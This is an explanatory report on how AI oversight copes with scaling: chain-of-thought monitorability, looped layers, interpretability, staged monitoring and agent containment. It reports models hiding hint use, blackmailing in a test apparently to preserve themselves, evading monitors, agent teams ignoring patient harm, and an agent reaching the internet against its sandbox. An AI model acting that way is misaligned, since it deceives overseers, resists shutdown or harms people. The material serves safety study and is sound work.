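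Model-generated data matters most when progress comes from distillation. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a "student" model on the reasoning of a more controllable "teacher" made the student more controllable too. A developer who trains each model on its predecessor's reasoning could therefore pass this controllability from one model to the next.

Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect because a model may write out reasoning it could have skipped, simply out of habit, and may not tend to censor its reasoning even if it can. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

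### Looped layers use more compute and write nothing extra

The November study also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Recurrent depth is the change that has caused the most alarm. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes information through some or all of its layers several times, instead of once, before writing each token.

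This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down. If each token gets r passes through all L layers, then

longest chain without writing ≈ L × r

A standard model with 100 layers has to write at least nine tokens during a calculation of 1,000 dependent steps. If it makes two passes through its layers per token, it has to write only four, and with ten passes it can finish the calculation without writing any.

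A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, so it uses more compute per token, as a bigger model does, but without adding weights. This is a form of inference scaling that produces no extra text. Progress from inference therefore helps a monitor only if the extra compute is used to generate text, and a chart of test scores against inference compute can't show whether it is. Someone deciding how much to spend on monitoring would need to know the number of passes through the layers as well as the number of tokens.

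Draganover cites evidence that looping can improve models' ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, beyond the gains from better perplexity. If so, a limit on pre-training loss wouldn't be enough to keep reasoning readable, because a developer could stay within the limit and add loops.

Press reports in September said that Astra used recurrent depth. In a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Several critics then became less concerned. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the reports "very bad if true" but now thought the change was minor. Another researcher compared looping on this scale to adding a few more layers, and would start to worry at something like 100 full passes per token,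 which in the example above would allow 10,000 steps of unwritten reasoning.

The larger worry, which several safety experts described to Fortune (2026), was that Astra might normalise looping and that other companies would take it much further. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, pointed out that OpenAI itself could now add many more loops. The depth of unwritten computation, which Redwood Research had already asked companies to report, seems a reasonable number to check these fears against. OpenAI's "factor of two" is a rough version of that disclosure, but OpenAI gave it in reply to a leak and nobody outside the company has checked it.

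### The dispute over what caused the decline

Tomek Korbak, first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, who was working at OpenAI when Astra came out, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. As evidence, Korbak cited that controllability had risen over the course of RL and was strongly correlated with no-CoT capability across a few generations of models.

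*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that better capabilities explain much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed. The essay extrapolates from earlier models to a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on AISI's maths problems, but AISI measured 31. It adds that nobody seems to have predicted such a large drop, and that OpenAI's March study had suggested the opposite about RL. The other possible causes it lists are the loops, accidental training on the chain of thought (which Anthropic has admitted to with some of its models), and pre-training data that now includes many discussions of how AI companies monitor their models.

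The 5-to-9-minute figure is a guess, and contamination could account for some of the excess. If it doesn't, Astra's horizon is 3.4 to 6 times what the essay expected. Doubling the network's depth might explain a factor of two if the horizon grows in proportion to depth, which nobody has shown. That would leave a factor of roughly two or three for other causes.

According to the essay, monitorability also fell most on tests where the reasoning might count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions, and stayed almost perfect on some others. OpenAI's breakdown suggests that the length of the reasoning explains part of this pattern. On three of the tests with large gaps, the difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of equal length. Destructive actions and patients' opinions were the exceptions, so a more worrying explanation, that Astra was choosing what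 to leave out, remains possible for those two tests.

The November study partly supports each side, since it finds effects from pre-training and RL as well as from some architectural changes. Outsiders can't easily investigate further, because OpenAI doesn't let the public run Astra with its reasoning switched off, and only OpenAI could run the cleanest experiment, which would be to train a similar model without loops. Dean Ball concluded that independent experts should be able to inspect such decisions and report on them, so that people don't have to argue about a model's architecture on social media.

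The answer matters because the possible causes have different remedies. Companies could agree to limit loops. If RL or model-generated data is the cause, OpenAI could change its training, and it is studying whether future runs can reverse the rise in controllability. But if the decline comes from better pre-training alone, a developer could prevent it only by giving up capability. According to the essay, this is the worst case, and monitoring of written reasoning would then be unlikely to last another year.

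In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that models are aligned. OpenAI doesn't name the limit, so readers can't tell how close Astra came to it.

### Training models to write more useful reasoning

Some people at OpenAI doubt that companies should base their safety plans on being able to read a model's reasoning. Joshua Achiam argued during the Astra dispute that readable reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. Shavit has the stronger argument as long as monitoring still catches problems, though Achiam is right that a company shouldn't have only one plan.

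It may also be possible to make reasoning more informative. The training stage that Anwar and colleagues propose in *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards mutual information between the chain of thought and the output:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, H(Y) is an observer's uncertainty about the output before reading the chain, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose a model cheats on half its tasks and the observer wants to know only whether it cheated, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. The mutual information is one bit if the chain always reveals whether the model cheated, and zero if the chain looks the same either way.

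This reward needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour and no monitor. Doing without a monitor is an advantage because OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to misbehave in ways the monitor can't detect. Anwar and colleagues repaired three models that had become harder to monitor for different reasons: compressed chains of thought, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The compressed model is probably the closest match to Astra, whose main problem was writing too little.

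They also applied the method to models with undamaged reasoning. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the chains contained more reasoning that affected the answer.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), identifies a weakness in this approach. It shows that a monitor needs not only some mutual information between the chain and the output but also the ability to extract it. A model could write in a private shorthand that fully determined the output, and score a full bit in the example above, while the monitor learned nothing. AISI found that some of Astra's phrases have no clear meaning, so this concern is not only theoretical.

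*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three training methods: imitating examples the researchers screened, RL with a larger model as the judge, and training the model on its own improved reasoning. The researchers test each method with three monitors, which guards against training a model to suit only one. But the largest model they train has 24 billion weights, less than 1% as many as Kimi K3. The March result on RL also came from a small model, and it didn't hold for Astra. So results from small models are weak evidence of what these methods would do in frontier models.

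Asking models to be transparent may also help. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less* tests such prompts on models that became less monitorable after researchers trained them to adopt a persona, even though the training had nothing to do with concealment. However, OpenAI found that asking Astra to be more monitorable made no difference, although asking it to be less monitorable worked.

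### When a model has to write and the monitor still misses it

The best argument for relying on written reasoning is that models can't do hard tasks without it. Dhoot tested this in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* by planting hints in questions given to 11 models from six families. When the hint gave an answer directly, models often followed it without admitting it. When using the hint required a calculation, they did this at close to the baseline rate. This agrees with earlier work by Emmons and colleagues, which covered only Google's Gemini models.

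But one model may need to write out its reasoning for a task that another can do without doing so. Most models need a chain of thought for long multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 don't. As models become able to do more without a chain of thought, a monitor can count on seeing the reasoning for fewer tasks. If AISI's measurements are right, Sol needs a chain of thought for maths problems that take a person between about 4 and 31 minutes, and Astra doesn't.

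OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed for a hard problem as unrelated text. It infers that the danger is mostly limited to harmful tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model might need to write out the technical part of a harmful task but not its purpose. In the same way, someone plotting a revolution could get a lot of use out of a notebook of train times and egg prices, even knowing that the secret police would read it.

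The health questions in Astra's system card show that a monitor can miss things even when the model has no harmful purpose. More reasoning tokens wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the chain of thought already contained a complete and plausible explanation.

A monitor that also sees the model's actions can catch some of what the written reasoning leaves out, such as a deleted file or a changed permission. It is much worse at catching harm from a biased judgement or a deliberately poor answer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

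## Whether interpretability gets easier or harder as models reason for longer

If a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal enough, researchers can look inside the model instead. They got noticeably better at this in 2026, at least with open-weight models. But most of their methods explain how a model chooses a single token, and a reasoning model may write 200,000 tokens before it answers.

### Explaining a single step

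Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. For each token the model processes, every neuron produces a number, called its activation, which affects what later layers do. Interpretability researchers look for features, the concepts that these numbers represent, such as "this text is about the Titanic". They then trace circuits, the paths through which features activate other features and eventually affect the next token. To check that a feature matters, they can switch it off, or steer the model by adding the feature's pattern to its activations, and see how the model's behavior changes.

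A probe does less but is easier to build. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. It can flag a dishonest answer but doesn't show how the model produced it.

For years, trying to interpret a network one neuron at a time seemed hopeless, because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into features that are easier to interpret. The second network only approximates the first, and researchers have to train another for each new model.

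In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. A 2023 project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. The new estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well.

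Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supply firmer numbers for another Qwen model, which sends each token through a few specialised blocks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the descriptions, a second model could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. (Random text is an easy comparison. Passages on a closely related subject would be a harder one.)

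Some of the confusion about neurons came from looking only at what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, so researchers can trace circuits without training a second network.

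A convincing description can still be wrong, though. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Practical tests are more reassuring. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

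### Whether smaller models are harder to read

If progress comes from inference, models could stay smaller, because longer reasoning can substitute for size. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Kidd was unsure whether smaller models would be easier to interpret, since a small model might have to represent a large model's concepts with fewer neurons.

Cammarata's experiments suggest that networks respond to a lack of space in a less troublesome way. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and could broadly understand all of them. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular cars. This only partly answers Kidd, who was comparing models of equal ability, because a smaller image network presumably also recognises fewer things.

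*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models needs per token to keep its rise in loss within 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million weights, needs 37.9% of its neurons, and the largest, with 27 billion, needs 21.5%. So the small model uses its neurons more densely, but it needs only about 14,000 of them per token, compared with 286,000 for the large one. This difference was much smaller in other families, down to 1.4-fold between the smallest and largest Granite models.

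Longer reasoning can cancel this advantage. For a whole answer,

neuron activations to explain = neurons needed per token × tokens

The small Gemma model loses its twentyfold advantage per token if it writes more than twenty times as many tokens. Reasoning models can exceed that multiple, as Sonnet 3.7 did on competition mathematics. Swapping a large model for a small one that reasons longer isn't realistic here, because no amount of reasoning would bring a 270-million-weight model level with one a hundred times its size on hard tasks. But the advantage per token and the increase in tokens are of similar size.

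Labelling neurons is a separate job that researchers do once per model. The percentages imply that the small Gemma model has about 37,000 neurons and the large one about 1.3 million, so a smaller model needs less labelling. The same labels apply to every answer a model gives, but explaining a particular long answer takes extra work.

### From one step to thousands

A model takes a thousand times as many steps to write a 200,000-token answer as a 200-token one. Explaining each step separately would miss how earlier steps affect later ones. The model reads its own earlier text, so a remark near the beginning can determine what it writes 100,000 tokens later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) argues that methods built for a single pass through the network are too fine-grained for long reasoning, and studies sentences instead.

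They took ten hard mathematics problems and collected one correct and one incorrect answer to each from a 14-billion-weight reasoning model. The answers averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At each sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after, then compared the final answers:

importance of a sentence = D(answers without it ‖ answers with it)

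D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as their distributions differ more. The researchers left out replacement sentences that meant much the same as the original, since those reveal little about whether the original mattered.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most, and routine calculation mattered less. In one problem, the model had to work out how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led it to the right answer, 19. Its chance of success jumped at that sentence, before it had started the conversion. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect the jump.

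The method is expensive. If a researcher resamples r times at each of n sentences in an answer of T tokens, and the average continuation covers half the answer, then

tokens to generate ≈ r × n × T / 2

That is about 30 million tokens for one of these answers, or 7,000 times its length. Longer answers have more sentences to test, so the number of tokens needed grows with the square of the answer's length. An answer of 200,000 tokens would take about 68 billion tokens to analyse, a million times as many as an answer of 200. Testing only 144 points in the longer answer would cut this to about 1.4 billion, but might miss the sentence that mattered.

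A method that takes less compute is to block the model from attending to one sentence and measure the effect on later ones. Across the 20 answers, its results had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those from resampling, so it can't simply replace resampling.

Resampling can also reveal that a written reason isn't the real one. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applied it to a test in which a model can resort to blackmail, apparently to save itself. Four open-weight models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out the plan had more effect. A monitor would have been right to flag the remarks about survival, but training the models not to make them would probably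 have done little to prevent blackmail.

Macar and colleagues also studied chains of thought that were influenced by a hint the model didn't mention. They pasted increasingly long portions of 40 such chains into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the portion grew, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. In their wider set of chains, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. Comparing hundreds of chains could therefore reveal a hint's influence, but a monitor looking for one incriminating sentence would miss it.

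### Whether RL builds new mechanisms or reuses old ones

A developer might spend a year labelling the features of a base model and then train it further. How much of that work still applies depends on whether the further training creates new mechanisms in the model.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, they

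1. used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result;
2. found a steering pattern for each kind that makes the base model take that step;
3. let the base model write the answer, and steered it only where the reasoning model would have chosen a different token.

If the base model already has the right mechanisms and lacks only the judgement of when to use them, it should now perform almost as well as the reasoning model. The measure is

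share recovered = (steered score − base score) / (reasoning score − base score)

The share averaged about 76% for models trained with RL alone and 11% for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that started from the same 32-billion-weight base and reached similar scores on a set of competition mathematics problems:

| How the reasoning model was trained | Base score | Steered score | Reasoning score | Share recovered |
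|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 61% | 82% | 96% | 60% |
| Distillation | 61% | 66% | 98% | 15% |
| Distillation-style training, then RL | 61% | 66% | 98% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues replaced the steering patterns with random ones, the kind of check Méloux and colleagues call for, and the base model did worse than with no steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds or changes mechanisms. They acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models might instead reflect weaknesses in their method.

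Several studies of small models suggest that RL mainly helps models make better use of what they already have. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level mathematics problems that a model got right only after RL, and finds that the base model could already solve all 29 if it had 64 attempts at each. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that RL mainly picks out and refines reasoning patterns from pre-training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studies models of up to 1.5 billion weights and attributes their gains to better use of information already in the prompt.

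The best evidence on the other side comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a model from scratch on a puzzle of shortening strings of letters using fixed rules, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it took. They then trained it with RL on a mix of problems, 40% of which had ordinary solutions too long for its 256-token limit. Before RL, the model couldn't solve any of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but afterward 16 attempts were usually enough.

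The model had learned to combine steps. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could rewrite "bae" as "a" directly, without writing "bc" first. Combined steps became more common than single steps about 12,500 rounds into training. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on logic circuits.

The two sets of results can be compatible. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also finds that longer training can add modest reasoning improvements, so old mechanisms probably dominate at first and new combinations come later. Frontier developers use far more RL than any of these studies did. The puzzle also suggests that training models to be brief has a drawback, because the steps the model stopped writing had moved inside the network, where only interpretability could find them.

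Distillation seems to be the least favourable case for reusing old work, but Venhoff and colleagues' distilled models had copied a different and much larger model. In the loop Gwern describes, a model learns from an earlier version of itself, which may change its mechanisms less. Abdulsalam and colleagues tried something close to this by training their model on its own successful attempts. The model improved quickly and then levelled off, and it also learned many invalid steps, because an attempt can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.

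### Monitoring reasoning that never becomes text

Training-led progress tends to increase what models can do without a written chain of thought (CoT), which leaves less for a monitor to read. In the extreme case, called neuralese or latent reasoning, there are no written steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much a monitor loses when reasoning is latent.

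Researchers trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to answer with written reasoning, latent reasoning or no reasoning. They then added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and had monitors predict whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Some monitors read text, including rough translations of the latent steps, and others were probes. A monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a random case where the hint changed the answer above a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

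In mathematics, written reasoning helped the monitor a lot. When the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Text monitors did about as well on latent reasoning when the latent steps were translated into text. On common-sense questions, written reasoning gave no advantage, because a model can find plausible support for almost any answer. There, the contradiction rate was 26% when the model relied on the hint and 7% otherwise. Probes on the activations behind the final answer did best in most cases, whether the reasoning was written or latent. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written.

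That conclusion holds less well when the questions change. These are the probes' scores on common-sense questions:

| Type of reasoning | Familiar question set | New question set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent, trained mainly on final answers | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent, trained to match each written step | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On the new set, the probe for one latent model was barely better than guessing, while the probe for written reasoning lost only 0.05. Monitors in real use constantly have to handle unfamiliar questions, so the type of reasoning may matter more than the main result suggests.

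The experiment covers one small model that the researchers had trained to rely on hints. They could label every example by running the question again without the hint, but nobody has a comparable way to label a frontier model's secret plans. Ferreira and colleagues add that models can learn to evade probes, just as they can learn to hide things from a monitor that reads their text.

### What researchers must redo for each model

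Neuron labels and probes are made for one set of weights. In the deployment-led case, people may run the same weights for longer and longer, so the labels stay correct and researchers get more use out of the work of making them. Probes still need retesting, because a week-long agent run may produce activations unlike any in their training examples.

Every new pre-trained model needs its own labels and probes, but the methods for producing them seem to carry over. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3. Since AI agents can now write the labels, relabelling should get cheaper as inference gets cheaper.

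A model that has had only RL since pre-training is probably easier to interpret than a distilled one. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pre-training, so an auditor could start from the base model's labels and look for neurons whose behaviour has changed. After distillation, the auditor should trust the old labels less. Gwern's view implies that the weights would contain the new capability, but researchers might have to work out afresh how each generation of models produces it.

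Resampling needs no labels and works on any model that reasons in text. It suits the deployment-led case best, though the compute it requires also grows fastest there. Researchers can't use it to study steps that the model never writes, so heavy use of latent reasoning or looped layers would leave them relying on probes and circuits. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's methods work on the labs' private architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

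If progress will be training-led, with less and less written reasoning, funders should move money towards interpretability. If it will be deployment-led, total interpretability funding might stay about the same, but more of it would go to studying long chains of thought and less to studying single steps. In either case, outsiders can do little of this work on closed models, because probes need the model's activations and resampling needs the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI shows to the public only in summary.

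## Whether oversight can keep pace with the compute that agents use

Developers already use models whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, so they need safeguards that work even if a model is untrustworthy. In AI control, a more trusted system typically checks the work of a more capable one, and people decide the cases the checker can't settle. The checker is usually another AI model, because agents write far more than people can read. The developer might trust the checker because it has behaved well for a long time, or because it is too weak to carry out a harmful plan of its own.

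How well a checker can oversee an agent depends largely on the capability gap between them and the share of compute spent on checking. A much weaker checker may not understand what the agent is doing. If the share of compute is too small, the checker has to skip most of the agent's work.

### Giving the checker time to think

Deployment-led progress helps monitors as well as agents. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues had a range of models monitor the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking, and varied how hard each one reasoned. Larger models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better with more effort, especially when they could read the agent's chain of thought. The researchers doubt, however, that developers could safely rely on future systems whose monitors see only actions or short chains of thought, unless those monitors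 become far better.

Suppose that the ability to do a task and the ability to check it both rise with the logarithm of compute, and that one scale can measure both. If the agent and the checker each get k times as much compute, then

change in gap = (b_agent − b_checker) · log10(k)

where each b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. With equal slopes, the gap stays the same however long both of them think. If the agent gains 11 points per tenfold increase and the checker gains 8, a hundredfold increase widens the gap by 6 points. Reading the agent's reasoning makes the checker's slope steeper, so as models write less of it down, the checker gets less out of any extra compute.

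Training-led progress makes checking harder, because each new model may be well ahead of the older models the developer trusts. At the exchange rates given for legal thresholds, a checker trained with a tenth of the agent's compute needs 10 to 100 times the usual inference to match the agent. If checking normally takes 5% as much compute as the agent uses, it would then take 50% to 500% as much. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since finding a flaw is often easier than doing the work, and older models tend to cost less per token. But if the checker is far enough behind, it may be unable to match the agent with any amount of inference.

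The developer could remove the gap by having the new model check copies of itself, but the checker would then be no more trustworthy than the agent. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and developers often build them from their own internal models. Both writers want outside evaluators to test whether those monitors are trustworthy, separately from whether they are good at catching misbehaviour.

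When progress comes through distillation, an older model may be able to keep up with its successor for a while. If language models follow AlphaGo Zero's pattern, a trusted older model with a large inference budget would still be stronger than a distilled successor that answers quickly, so it could check the successor's work. But for each check, the developer would have to pay for the long inference that distillation was supposed to avoid. The older model would also fall behind once the successor got a large inference budget too.

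### What checking costs as use grows

If checking an agent takes 5% as much compute as the agent uses, an agent that uses 100 units needs 5 units of checking. If the agent's use rises a hundredfold to 10,000 units, the compute needed for checking also rises a hundredfold, to 500 units, but stays at 5% of the agent's use.

Whether the developer can afford the larger oversight bill depends on whether the agent uses the extra compute on more jobs or on the same job. A hundred times as many finished jobs should bring in enough money to cover the bill. If the agent instead uses a hundred times as much compute on the same job, checking that job also costs a hundred times as much.

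OpenAI's actual share is higher than 5%. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) put the monitoring overhead in August at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it varied widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this cost comes from internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the overhead for the whole company.

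On a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead for checking leaves the agents with 1/1.2 of the compute, or 83%. The developer can run a sixth fewer jobs or give each job a sixth less compute. On AISI's hacking tasks, where a tenfold increase in compute raises scores by about 11.4 points, giving each job a sixth less would lower scores by about 0.9 points. A developer can therefore use some inference compute for checking and lose little capability.

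OpenAI keeps the share down by checking in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. The probes check every token, and the later stages see only what the earlier ones pass on. The total is

share = c0 + p1·c1 + p2·c2 + …

where c0 is the cost of the first stage, p is the fraction of the agent's work that reaches a later stage, and c is what that stage costs relative to the work it examines. To take invented numbers, suppose the probes cost 1%. A reviewer that uses as much compute as the agent did sees 10% of the work, and an investigator that uses ten times as much sees 0.5%. The total is 1% + 10% + 5%, or 16%. The developer could double the investigator's effort for another 5%. But no later stage can catch what the probes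 miss.

Developers can add chips more easily than human reviewers. Suppose the automated stages wrongly send one run in 1,000 to a person, who spends 15 minutes on it. At 10,000 runs a day, reviewers would spend two and a half hours a day on ten false alarms. At a million runs a day, they would spend 250 hours on 1,000 false alarms, which would occupy about 31 people full-time. To keep the same staff, the developer would have to cut the rate of false alarms a hundredfold.

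Longer runs can also push up the share itself. OpenAI warns that when a model works alone for hours, days or weeks, checking individual actions is no longer enough to track the intent of the whole run. Suppose the monitor re-reads the full record every 10,000 tokens. For a run of T tokens,

tokens read ≈ T² / 20,000

A monitor that rereads the whole record at each check reads about 50 million tokens over a run of a million tokens, and about 500 billion over a run of 100 million, so a run 100 times longer requires 10,000 times as much reading. The monitor can avoid most of this reading by storing its earlier computation or working from summaries, though a summary may leave out an important detail. It could also read the record once at the end, which takes the least compute but is too late to prevent anything.

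### Teams of agents behave differently from single ones

Running a team of agents is another way to use more inference on a job, and the team can go wrong even if every member is well behaved. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) documents the pattern in its title, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigates its causes.

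In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Meeting both targets was impossible on the test patients, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model and couldn't contact each other.

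| Model | Change in sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about −59 |

The test set included 28 patients with sepsis, so the software built by Mythos Preview's teams missed 16 or 17 more of them on average. The more capable models did worse on this task, but Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend across tasks. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. An evaluator who has tested only the single agent therefore knows little about how a team of the same agents will behave.

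Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Developers usually want agents to stay within their assignments, so a monitor that read each transcript separately might find nothing to flag.

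An agent's peers can also make its behaviour worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that cited what its peers were doing as a reason to continue a real cyberattack.

Using more compute for checks within the team didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat, a separate reviewer for each coder, peer review among the coders, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, only the group chat made a difference, and it helped only partially, with two of the models.

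In the most reliable remedy, which needed no extra agents, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder took responsibility for meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Part of the effect came from the document making agents more cautious in general, so the researchers also compared the teams with single agents that had received a safety reminder.

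All five models come from Anthropic. The tasks also force a choice between safety and cost, so the gap may be smaller on tasks without that trade-off. Still, the results suggest that a funder who expects more teams should fund work on how developers organise them, as well as larger budgets for monitors.

### Containing agents and stopping them

Oversight also requires a way to stop an agent after a monitor raises an alert. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet, which its environment was supposed to prevent. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop should have followed but failed, so the run went on for roughly two and a half hours from the alert until employees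 shut it down manually.

OpenAI had set a rule in August that staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It isn't public whether the rule covered this alert, but the run continued for about five times that long. The monitor had raised the alert, so a better monitor wouldn't have made much difference.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced the company's central system for stopping research jobs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. A monitor sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. The next time that job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service is back. The whole process can take up to 35 seconds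 because the system briefly stores recent permission checks.

Stopping agents quickly matters more when more of them are running. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent wrote 100 tokens a second, they would produce 35 million tokens in 35 seconds, the stopping limit given in the article's title, and 9 billion in two and a half hours.

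The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. If staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, Control Room would have ended the run about 16 minutes after the first contact. Detection would have taken nearly all of that time, so faster monitors would now help more than a faster switch.

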